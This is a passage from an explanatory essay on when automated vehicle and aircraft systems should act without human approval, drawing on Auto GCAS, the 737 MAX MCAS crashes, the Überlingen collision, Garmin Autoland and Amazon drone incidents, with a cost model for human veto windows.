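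The Act requires the keeper to record when supervisors release manoeuvres, how long signals take, and what commands the vehicle receives. People with a claim can demand the data they need to pursue it. But the Act's list doesn't expressly include refusals or when the vehicle first sent a request for release. Both would be needed to show that a supervisor had answered too late, and would also help regulators decide how many vehicles one supervisor can handle.

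Drivers are in a weaker position under Regulation 171. It is fair to hold a driver responsible for confirming a dangerous lane change, but less fair if the system started it and the driver only failed to stop it. The regulation sets requirements for cars, not drivers, so national courts still decide who pays. A court could find that the system gave too little notice for a reasonable driver to react, and hold the carmaker partly liable.

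The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. It also warns against underestimating what supervision demands of people. UK law follows the first principle. The person in the driver's seat, the *user-in-charge*, generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car gives proper notice. A company answers to the regulator for the driving, and a vehicle with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator. For injuries, a 2018 act requires the insurer to pay the victim first, then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

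## Aircraft that take over from the pilot: ground avoidance, collision avoidance and the 737 MAX

Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a system that takes control without the pilot's authorisation and pulls the aircraft away from the ground. The Air Force credits it with saving 12 pilots. The Boeing 737 MAX also had software that moved the flight controls without the pilots' authorisation, and it played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people. Both systems acted without authorisation, so that cannot explain the difference in their outcomes.

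The F-16 system is meant to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Air Force Magazine reports that these crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Some of these pilots are disoriented or distracted. Others have passed out in a hard turn, which incapacitates them for about 28 seconds, according to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025).

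The Air Force tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the automatic system's development at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems without any change in its accident rate. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains that the warning had to sound early enough for conscious pilots to react. It therefore often sounded when the pilot had everything under control, and pilots learned to ignore it.

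### How the F-16 avoids the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works as follows:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation show where the aircraft is on this map.
2. The software selects a fan-shaped area ahead of the aircraft, which bends into the turn if the aircraft is turning. In a steep dive it selects an octagon instead, because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction.
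3. It divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each. This gives a simple profile of the ground ahead.
4. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level now and pulled up at 5 g, a force that makes pilots feel five times their normal weight.
5. If that path touches the profile, the flight computer carries out the same manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

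The fourth step makes the system act late. It does nothing, however steep the dive, as long as the pull-up would still clear the ground.

Griffin and colleagues say the system must, in order of precedence, do no harm, not interfere with the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. It therefore becomes inactive if preventing a collision might damage the aircraft or interfere with the mission. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists more detailed rules. The system may not activate during aerial refuelling or landing, or when a subsystem it needs has failed. The pilot must be able to interrupt a manoeuvre or switch the system off.

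Saving lives ranks last among Auto GCAS's priorities because pilots can switch the system off, as they had done with earlier systems that annoyed them. AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. If half the pilots switched it off, it would prevent only 49%.

The ranking means the system misses some real hazards. It goes into standby when the landing gear is down, so it offers no protection on the final approach. Several air forces asked for protection there, but a study found that automatic pull-ups would probably cause too many false activations during landing. Griffin and colleagues proposed automating parts of the landing instead.

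### Waiting until the pilot would have acted

To find out how late Auto GCAS should activate, test pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*). According to Burns, pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds, and the designers set the system to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left.

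Burns describes the 1.5 seconds as time to impact, but Lyons and colleagues count to the end of the time budget, the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would just clear the ground. The difference matters in a dive. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 900 km/h loses 177 m of height every second, and a 5-g pull-up needs about 450 m, ignoring the time it takes to roll level and reach 5 g. The pull-up must therefore start at least 2.5 seconds before impact.

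| Height above ground | Time left to start a 5-g pull-up | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 850 m | 2.25 s | Last chance to ask a person who needs 2.25 s to answer |
| 715 m | 1.5 s | Pilots pull up by choice |
| 590 to 495 m | 0.8 to 0.25 s | Auto GCAS activates |
| 450 m | 0 | Last chance to pull up |

The 2.25 seconds is the average from urgent takeovers in cars, and a fighter pilot may well be faster. But the system would have to request approval when most pilots were about to pull up anyway, so nearly all requests would be unnecessary. By the time Auto GCAS activates, a pilot who was going to pull up has almost certainly done so. The pilot's inaction is the best evidence that the hazard is real, and the system gets that evidence by waiting.

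Automatic emergency braking in cars uses the same principle, but at motorway speeds a car that waits until the driver's last chance to swerve can no longer stop in time. The F-16 does not face this trade-off, because a 5-g pull-up half a second before it would be too late avoids the ground completely.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it did not give false alarms. The pilots also mentioned its reliability in tests and its use of a manoeuvre they had learned in training. Before the system activates, two arrow-shaped marks move towards each other on the pilot's head-up display, so the takeover does not come as a surprise. Test pilots know far more about a system than most of its users, but ordinary pilots seem to have accepted it too. According to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who worked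 on the system, said that pilots had strongly resisted it but changed their minds within weeks of its introduction.

Pilots can also help the ground-avoidance system recover the aircraft. The first pilot the system saved also pulled back on the stick, reached 7 g, and recovered about 400 m higher than the system would have alone.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Few of these pilots could have recovered by themselves with less than a second left, and at least one, a student, was unconscious. An AFRL specialist says the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 versions that first received it. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs,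 EA-18s* reported that the Navy would also adopt it.

Lyons and colleagues warn that a successful ground-avoidance system may lead pilots to fly more aggressively if they believe it will always save them. These pilots may use the marks on the display to judge how close to the ground they can get.

### How MCAS pushed the nose down

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled close to a stall. To make it handle as regulators required, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing did not intend MCAS as an emergency system.

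MCAS activated when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off, and the *angle of attack* (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high. Boeing first intended MCAS for steep turns at high speed. During development, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit on stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, as Bellamy (2019) reports from the Indonesian investigation.

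On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and on this flight it used the faulty one. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain raised it with the electric trim switches on his control wheel. Five seconds after he released them, MCAS pushed the nose down again because the sensor still read too high. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

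The Indonesian investigators, KNKT, listed nine contributing factors. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* recounts that one was the dependence on a single sensor. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were also on the list. Following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unexpected movement within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing had not examined repeated false activations in a simulator. The investigators also criticised Boeing for leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

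Pilots could override MCAS in theory, but every way of doing so had a flaw:

- **Pulling back on the control column.** On earlier 737s, this stopped the stabiliser from moving the other way. Boeing disabled that function for MCAS, which would otherwise not have worked.
- **Using the trim switches.** These stopped MCAS only for a few seconds.
- **Cutting power to the stabiliser motor.** Two switches did this, and a different crew had used them to save the same aircraft the day before. But the pilots first had to recognise the problem. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column and made the instruments disagree about speed and altitude.
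- **Turning the stabiliser by hand.** With the power cut, the pilots had to turn a wheel in the cockpit, which could be too stiff to move at high speed.

The last of these flaws mattered on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. By then, Boeing had told airlines how to respond to a false activation. The crew cut the power but could not turn the wheel far enough because the aircraft was flying too fast. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The Ethiopian investigators named the repeated nose-down commands as the most probable cause in their final report of December 2022. The US NTSB agreed about the commands but objected that the report covered too little of the crew's handling of the aircraft.

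In the cost model, a machine should act only if the odds that the hazard is real exceed F/H, the harm from a needless manoeuvre divided by the harm from a missed hazard. A false activation of MCAS could destroy the aircraft, so F was at least as large as H, and MCAS should have acted only when the hazard was more than 50% likely to be real. A reading from one sensor is not enough evidence for that. To use invented numbers, suppose an airliner with its flaps up comes close to stalling once in a million flights, and a sensor gets stuck on a high reading once in 100,000. Only about 9% of high readings would then be correct. The same problem exists whenever the hazard is rarer than the fault that imitates it.

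Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts once per event instead of repeatedly, and the pilot can always counter it by pulling back on the column. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020.

### When the machine decides and the pilot flies

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) chooses the manoeuvre but leaves the pilot to fly it. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates when they will be closest. If the risk of collision becomes serious, it issues a *resolution advisory*, a spoken and displayed instruction such as "climb". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

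TCAS is designed on the assumption that pilots start to respond within 5 seconds of the first advisory and within 2.5 seconds if the advisory changes. The first allowance is longer than the 3 seconds that Boeing allowed for a response to MCAS, even though TCAS gives pilots exact instructions and they practise the response in training.

Pilots can fly the manoeuvre themselves because TCAS predicts much further ahead than Auto GCAS. A typical advisory calls for a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute (7.6 m/s). If it comes 36 seconds before the two aircraft would meet and the pilot takes the full 5 seconds to respond, the pilot's aircraft climbs or descends about 225 m in the time left. Another 5 seconds of delay would reduce that by only 38 m, so L in the model is small.

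The worst failure of this arrangement, which had little to do with slow reactions, began on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The timeline draws on *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators, and on accounts of it by the journalist Learmount and the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

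| Time before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 s | TCAS alerts the 757's crew to nearby traffic. |
| 43 s | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend, and its crew begins to do so. |
| 36 s | TCAS tells the 757 to descend and the Tupolev to climb. |
| 34 s | The 757's crew switches off the autopilot to follow the advisory. |
| 29 s | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev, which keeps descending. |
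| 13 s | The 757's crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller. |
| 8 s | TCAS tells the Tupolev to increase its climb. |
| 0 s | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on board die. |

The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the collision avoidance system or both had followed the controller. The 757 had descended about 340 m, so it would have passed well below the Tupolev if the Tupolev had stayed level. If the 757 had stayed level, the controller's instruction would have separated them. They collided because one crew followed the system and the other followed the controller, who did not know about the system's instructions.

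According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the BFU gave two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending after TCAS told them to climb. But it is hard to blame the crew alone. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) notes that under US rules, pilots were to follow TCAS over a controller, while International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules did not address the question. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board had already nearly collided after a trainee controller's instruction contradicted TCAS.

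In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures so that pilots must follow an advisory even when a controller tells them to do something else, unless following it would be dangerous. According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". A later version of TCAS is better at reversing its advice when two aircraft climb or descend together, as they did over Überlingen.

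A pilot's power to refuse a TCAS advisory is a safeguard, as it is with other machines, but refusing can also endanger the other aircraft, whose manoeuvre is designed to work when both crews comply. A pilot who sees the other aircraft out of the window may have good reason to doubt the advisory, but cannot know what the other crew is about to do.

Airbus later developed an autopilot mode that flies the collision-avoidance advisory itself, and European regulators approved it on the A380 in 2009. The mode prevents slow and wrong-way responses, but only if the autopilot is on when the advisory comes. The pilot can still disconnect the autopilot and take over. A crew already descending by hand on a controller's instruction would still have to decide whether to follow the controller or a conflicting advisory.

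For fighters, AFRL has gone further with a system that selects from nine escape manoeuvres, coordinates with the other aircraft and flies the selected one at the last moment. The laboratory considers it ready, but the aircraft still lack a suitable data link. Drones need automatic avoidance because they have no pilot on board.

### Landing for a pilot who may be unconscious

Garmin's Autoland is meant for light aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. Once active, it chooses an airport, announces its intentions by radio, lands and stops on the runway. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot seems incapacitated.

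Autoland first did so in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure just after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The operator's chief executive said Autoland activated by itself after cabin pressure fell below a safe level, according to Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

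Neither pilot was incapacitated, as AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) makes clear. They could have overridden the system. They put on oxygen masks and decided to leave it on, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The incident at first looked like a machine rescuing an unresponsive crew, partly because the FAA's statement said the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control.

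The landing is therefore good evidence that Autoland can fly and land an aircraft in an emergency, but not that it can tell when a pilot is incapacitated. The activation could even count as a false one, though with minor consequences, since a crew flew the aircraft to Oklahoma the next day.

A loss of cabin pressure is still a strong case for acting without permission. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement before it causes unconsciousness, and people often don't notice it, so a pilot who says that all is well may be wrong. The system can also help before it has determined whether the pilot is conscious. AIN reports that the pressure problem triggered an emergency descent, which helps the pilots in either case by taking the aircraft down to thicker air.

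### Why the same power was safe in one aircraft

The table compares the four designs, with MCAS as it was in 2018.

| | Evidence it relies on | What it can do | How the pilot overrides it | What pilots knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Navigation data and a terrain map, with monitors that block activation after a fault | One roll and 5-g pull-up, then returns control | Interrupts it or switches it off | Training, moving marks on the display and a sound |
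| MCAS | One angle-of-attack sensor | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement, again and again | Cuts power to the motor, then turns a wheel by hand | Nothing in the manuals |
| TCAS | Signals from the other aircraft and its own altitude | Gives instructions only, unless linked to an autopilot | Does not follow the advisory | Training and spoken instructions |
| Autoland | Cabin pressure and signs that the pilot is unresponsive | Flies the rest of the trip and lands | Disconnects it | Messages on the cockpit screens |

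Auto GCAS has more power over the aircraft than MCAS had. It can cancel the pilot's inputs and pull five times the force of gravity, so tighter limits on its power can't be the main explanation for its better record. The direction of the manoeuvre matters more, because a needless pull-up usually takes the aircraft away from the ground, whereas MCAS could needlessly push the nose down at low altitude.

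Auto GCAS also has no backup for some of its parts, although its flight computer has four parallel channels. Griffin and colleagues describe monitors that check these parts and block the manoeuvre if they find a fault. The aircraft then flies without the system, as F-16s did for decades before it existed. MCAS could have failed just as harmlessly, because a 737 MAX is still flyable without it. Boeing only needed to make MCAS do nothing when the two existing sensors disagreed, which would not have required a third sensor.

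Telling pilots about MCAS would have helped the Lion Air crew, but the Ethiopian Airlines crash suggests that telling them is not enough. The Ethiopian crew knew more than the Lion Air pilots and used the switches Boeing recommended, but could not undo what MCAS had already done. An override has to let pilots reverse the manoeuvre as well as stop it.

### Ground avoidance for light aircraft

Pilots of light aircraft fly into the ground too, often after ignoring or disabling a warning system. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the FAA, proposes how regulators could approve an automatic ground-avoidance system for these aircraft. A light aircraft's autopilot usually pulls less than 2 g, so it has to begin its escape earlier than an F-16's system does and is more likely to annoy the pilot. In tests,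 the system partly made up for this by considering several escape routes, such as a turn away from a mountain.

LeClair and colleagues distinguish a nuisance activation, which comes a little early for a predictable reason, from an erroneous one, which comes from a fault and may create a danger. Citing the 737 MAX, they argue that showing that the system prevents collisions isn't enough, because it may also cause some. They therefore use a *risk ratio*, the number of collisions with the system divided by the number without it. If there would be 100 collisions without the system, and it prevents 90 of them but causes 5 new ones, the ratio is 0.15.

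A poor system can appear to have a good ratio if the crashes it causes are counted incorrectly. LeClair and colleagues suggest allowing one dangerous erroneous activation per 10,000 flight hours near airports and one per 100,000 hours in cruise. The limit near airports looks generous, because if pilots failed to correct one in ten of these activations, the system would cause one crash per 100,000 hours there, about the same as the US rate of fatal accidents from all causes in light aircraft. The researchers would reduce this risk by suppressing most activations near airports, much as Auto GCAS goes into standby when the landing gear is down.

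Flight tests alone can't show that a system meets such limits. To be 95% sure that dangerous activations occur less than once in 100,000 hours, testers would need about 300,000 hours without one, and this programme flew 61 hours. LeClair and colleagues therefore want to run large numbers of simulated flights with random variations. Simulations can cover far more hours, but they include only the faults that someone thought of. Boeing, for example, had not simulated a faulty sensor that triggered MCAS repeatedly.

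## Drones: avoiding collisions and flying on when the link is lost

A drone's pilot is on the ground, often out of sight of the aircraft, and controls it over a radio link that can fail. One person may watch many drones at once and can fall behind, as Waymo's remote staff did in the blackout. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop while someone decides, because it has to keep moving to stay up, and one with rotors can hover only until its battery runs low.

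The sky is much emptier than a road, so good sensors can detect another aircraft from kilometres away. The remote pilot may then have most of a minute to choose a manoeuvre.

### From detection to manoeuvre

The law expects pilots on board to see other aircraft and avoid them. Drones do the equivalent through *detect-and-avoid*, which combines sensors, software and usually a remote pilot. For larger drones, the main US standard is DO-365, from the standards body RTCA. A typical system works like this:

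1. Sensors detect another aircraft. Many aircraft broadcast their own position by radio, using a system called ADS-B. To detect one that doesn't, the drone needs radar, cameras or something similar.
2. Software predicts the paths of both aircraft and checks whether they will stay *well clear* of each other, which leaves a much larger gap than they need to avoid a collision.
3. If they won't, the remote pilot gets a caution about 55 seconds before the aircraft would stop being well clear. If the problem remains, a warning follows about 25 seconds before that moment.
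4. The display shows which headings and heights would keep the drone clear, and the pilot chooses one.
5. The pilot sends the command, and the drone's autopilot flies the manoeuvre.

*Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance* (Monk, Fern and colleagues, 2018) explains that the two alert levels indicate how soon the pilot should act. After a caution, the pilot has time to contact air traffic control before turning, but after a warning, the pilot should turn at once.

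Under DO-365, two aircraft are no longer well clear if three conditions hold at the same time. They are within 450 feet (137 m) of each other in height, they would pass within 4,000 feet (1.2 km) of each other horizontally on their current courses, and τ is 35 seconds or less, where

τ = (r² − D²)/(rv)

Here r is the horizontal distance between the two aircraft, v is their closing speed and D is 1.2 km. When the aircraft are far apart, τ is almost the same as r/v, the time to collision that a car's emergency braking uses. But τ reaches zero while they are still 1.2 km apart, which leaves a margin in case one of them turns.

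Suppose a drone flying at 100 knots (51 m/s) and a light aircraft flying at 120 knots (62 m/s) approach each other head-on at the same height, closing at 113 m/s. Setting τ to 35 seconds and solving for r, we find that they stop being well clear when they are 4.3 km apart. The alerts come 25 and 55 seconds before that.

| Event | Distance apart | Time until they meet |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 10.5 km | 93 s |
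| Warning | 7.1 km | 63 s |
| No longer well clear | 4.3 km | 38 s |

### How quickly remote pilots respond

In simulations with an early version of ACAS Xu, an automatic collision-avoidance system for drones, remote pilots took about 17 seconds on average to respond to guidance on staying well clear, including time spent coordinating with air traffic control. That is longer than the 2.25 seconds drivers needed in urgent takeovers, but a pilot who responds 17 seconds after the caution in the example still has 38 seconds before the aircraft are no longer well clear.

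If the pilot responds only to the warning, 8 seconds are left. At 3 degrees a second, a common rate of turn, the drone can change its heading by 24 degrees in that time. If it then flew straight, the aircraft would pass about 900 m apart. This counts as a failure to stay well clear, but it is far from a collision, so L is close to 0 in the cost model and asking a person makes sense.

NASA has run a series of simulations to find out which alerts help remote pilots most. One experiment compared three designs:

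- a caution only
- a caution, then a spoken warning
- a caution, then a spoken warning with its own symbol on the display

Each pilot used one of these designs, both with a traffic display built into the main screen and with a separate one. The researchers varied how early the first alert came, from 15 to 55 seconds before the aircraft would stop being well clear. Overall, the extra warning helped pilots in NASA's simulations respond faster and stay well clear more often. Earlier alerts and a traffic display directly in front of the pilot also helped.

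In the ACAS Xu simulations, some pilots failed even though they had enough time. One tried to return to the planned route too soon after avoiding the other aircraft. Others chose a poor manoeuvre or spent too long talking to air traffic control. Asking a person therefore adds some errors even when there is no rush.

Pilots can respond much faster if the system gives them a specific manoeuvre to fly. In another simulation, six drone pilots and four airline or other commercial pilots received direct instructions from TCAS. They mostly complied and were able to respond within the 5 seconds that TCAS allows. Much of the 17 seconds therefore goes into choosing and coordinating a manoeuvre. A pilot who only carries out the system's instruction saves that time but checks it less, like a driver who approves braking before understanding the scene.

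### When the sensors can't see far enough

The example assumes that the drone can detect the other aircraft from more than 10 km away. This is realistic if the aircraft broadcasts its position. If it doesn't, a small drone may have to rely on a lightweight radar with a range of only a few kilometres.

For aircraft that don't broadcast, newer versions of the standard use a smaller zone with a radius of 2,200 feet (670 m). With a sensor range of 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 km), the drone in the example has 35 seconds before the light aircraft enters this zone, so a 17-second response leaves 18 seconds to turn. With a range of 1.5 nautical miles (2.8 km), it has 19 seconds, and the same response leaves only 2 seconds.

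NASA's results with simulated short-range radars fit this calculation. Pilots coped until the range fell to 2 nautical miles, where shorter warnings worsened their performance. The researchers recommended a range of at least 2.5 nautical miles if a person is to choose the manoeuvre. They also found that cautions were of limited use with these radars, because the cautions delayed the drone's response without reliably giving pilots time to talk to air traffic control.

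The late manoeuvres had to be sharp, and pilots turned 99 degrees off course on average. The radar could not detect anything more than 110 degrees to either side of the drone's nose. After such a turn, the other aircraft may disappear from the display, leaving the pilot to turn back without knowing where it is.

### How ACAS Xu chooses a manoeuvre

ACAS Xu can choose an escape manoeuvre and let the autopilot fly it without waiting for the remote pilot. Its designers did most of the work of choosing in advance:

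1. They modelled how two aircraft might move from one second to the next, including random turns and changes of height.
2. They assigned costs to the outcomes. A near-collision has a very high cost, and an unnecessary manoeuvre has a low one.
3. A computer worked backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest. For each situation, it calculated the average cost of each possible action, assuming that the system would make the best choices afterwards. The results form a large table.
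4. In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft. Because these estimates are uncertain, it averages the costs over several situations that fit the sensor data.
5. It selects the action with the lowest average cost, which may be to turn, climb, descend or carry on. It repeats this as the encounter develops.

The table accounts for the option of deciding later. In an invented example, a near-collision has a penalty of 10,000 and a turn has a penalty of 10. A minute before the aircraft would meet, there is a 20% chance that the drone will have to turn later and a 1 in 10,000 chance that a later turn will fail. Waiting has an average penalty of 2 + 1 = 3, which is less than the 10 for turning immediately, so the drone should carry on. With half a minute left, the chance of having to turn later is still 20%, but the chance that a later turn will fail has risen to 1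 in 500. Waiting now has an average penalty of 2 + 20 = 22, so the drone should turn.

As with the F-16's ground-avoidance system, acting late prevents needless manoeuvres, because most aircraft that seem to be converging will miss each other anyway. A system that depends on a slow human response can't wait as long, so it has to turn the aircraft more often.

The remote pilot's knowledge is most useful early in an encounter, when the pilot can ask a controller what the other aircraft is about to do and choose a turn that doesn't take the drone over a crowd. Once a collision is close, a wrong or missing answer could be fatal, so it makes sense to let the pilot choose after the caution and have the drone act if the danger remains. This gives the pilot a veto window of sorts, although the pilot uses it to solve the problem rather than to stop the drone from acting.

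Automatic avoidance matters more when one pilot supervises many drones. Suppose a pilot has 20 drones, each drone produces one alert an hour, and each alert takes 17 seconds to handle. About one alert in eleven would arrive while the pilot was dealing with another. Earlier research found that pilots performed worse as they controlled more aircraft.

### Flying without the link

When the radio link fails, nobody can approve anything. Designers and operators therefore decide beforehand what the drone will do. There are four common responses:

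- **Hover.** The drone waits for the link to return. This works for a minute or two, if it has rotors and enough battery.
- **Return.** It climbs to a set height and flies back to where it took off, or to another chosen place.
- **Land.** It descends where it is or at a nearby site.
- **Continue.** It completes its planned route and lands at the end.

A drone may combine these, for example by hovering for 30 seconds and then returning. Large drones that fly among crewed aircraft also switch their transponders to code 7400, which signals to controllers that the link has failed. Controllers need to know the lost-link plan so that they can move other traffic out of the way.

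These plans are a form of *advance approval*. A person checks a manoeuvre before the flight and permits the drone to carry it out if certain conditions arise. The drone never has to wait for an answer, as it would if it needed authorisation during flight, but it isn't free to choose a manoeuvre that nobody has examined.

Advance approval reduces L to 0 in the cost model. But the person has to judge a situation before it happens, so the quality of their decision depends on how well they can predict it. For example, a plan to return at a height of 60 m is only safe if nothing taller has appeared along the route.

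### A route that was clear at seven o'clock

Two of Amazon's delivery drones showed how this can go wrong on 1 October 2025 in Tolleson, Arizona. Both were MK30s, which take off vertically and then fly like aeroplanes. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the US investigators' records, gives the sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| about 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area for obstacles and finds none. |
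| 7:30 to 8:00 | A construction crew raises a crane about 2 km from the drones' base. |
| 9:49 | The first drone hits the crane. |
| 9:56 | The second drone leaves the base. |
| 9:58 | The second drone hits the crane. |

The planned route was about 200 feet (61 m) above the ground, and the top of the crane was at almost the same height. Amazon scanned the area twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so an obstacle that went up at 8 a.m. could go unnoticed for about four hours. Nobody was hurt, but at least one drone's battery caught fire.

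These were ordinary deliveries and did not involve a lost link. But a return route approved after the same morning scan would have had the same flaw, and a drone without a link could not have received a correction.

The second crash was easier to prevent. The second drone took off about seven minutes after the first hit the crane. A rule that automatically withdrew permission for a route after the unexplained loss of a drone would have kept it at the base. This rule doesn't require better sensors, and a false alarm only delays some parcels.

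More frequent scans would help but can't remove the problem. The drone also needs to check the route as it flies, much as a car under UN Regulation 171 must check that the lane is still free after the driver has confirmed a lane change. Advance approval should mean that the drone may use a route if it still appears clear.

Amazon's MK30 drone can make what the company calls a "safe contingent landing" in response to obstacles, bad weather, air traffic and some system failures. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the drone switches to vertical flight and uses its sensors to search for a clear place to land. So a person approves this type of manoeuvre in advance, but the drone chooses the spot. This worked tolerably well in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, when an MK30 cut through an internet cable as it climbed away from a garden. The drone landed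 with damaged propellers, and nobody was hurt.

An earlier test ended in a collision. In February 2025, at its test site in Pendleton, Oregon, Amazon blocked an MK30 drone from both directions by putting a cart in the delivery area below it and flying another drone above it, according to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). Testing such combinations is the right way to find gaps in a plan, because a person who approves "climb away" and "land" separately may not consider what happens when neither is possible.

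### The drones that switched off their motors in the air

On 16 December 2024, two MK30s crashed at the same test site because they wrongly sensed that they had landed. The first had dropped a test package and returned to its landing pad, and was 217 feet (66 m) up when it cut power to all six propellers, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a republished Bloomberg report. Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet (56 m).

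The NTSB's probable cause for one of the Amazon MK30 crashes was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which made the motors lose power in flight, according to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) reports that the NTSB also told the New York Post that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down".

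The role of rain is doubtful. Bloomberg, citing the NTSB, reported that the update had made the lidar that measured the drones' height more prone to errors in rain. But FLYING says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

Bloomberg's sources also blamed a design change. The MK30's predecessor had two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, that the ground pushed in when it landed. It registered a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. The company called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented the crashes. It said it had found other ways to do the switches' job, and that the drone now uses several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause a crash.

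Amazon has a point, because squat switches had not prevented a similar crash five years earlier. An experimental Aurora passenger drone fell onto the runway in Manassas, Virginia, during an automatic landing in June 2019, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*. The software switched to ground mode if the squat switches closed or if it detected the sudden jolt of a landing. Strong vibration in flight set off the jolt detection, so the motors slowed to idle. A pilot and several engineers were supervising from a nearby building but had no time to prevent the crash.

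How the software combines the sensors' readings matters most. Suppose each sensor wrongly indicates a landing once in 10,000 flights, and their errors are unrelated. If any one of three sensors can stop the motors, they will stop by mistake about three times in 10,000 flights. If two of the three must agree, that falls to about three times in 100 million. Real errors are often related, so the improvement would be smaller but still large.

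The software also has good reason to wait before stopping the motors after landing. If the drone is on the ground, waiting keeps the propellers turning for a few seconds longer than necessary, which is a minor danger if nobody is near. If the drone is still in the air, stopping the motors destroys it and could kill someone below. In the cost model, F is far larger than H, so the software should be almost certain that the drone has landed before it acts. A drone that falls from 66 m hits the ground in less than 4 seconds, so no remote pilot could correct the mistake in time.

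Amazon halted its drone deliveries in January 2025 because, it said, dust in Arizona could interfere with the drones' altitude readings. It said the crashes were not the main cause. The FAA approved changes to the altitude system in March, and deliveries resumed in April.

### Who gives way under the US proposal

US operators have mostly needed special permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. In August 2025, the FAA proposed standing rules for such flights, called Part 108. They would replace the traditional remote pilot with an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who oversee the flights. Nobody would have to approve each avoidance manoeuvre. Operators would have to train the supervisors and coordinators and make sure they are fit for duty (DLA Piper, 2025).

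The dispute has mostly been about which aircraft must avoid the other. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) sets out the proposal. Drones would have the right of way over crewed aircraft, except when the crewed aircraft is:

- broadcasting its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative
- in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports
- taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport
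- over the most densely populated areas

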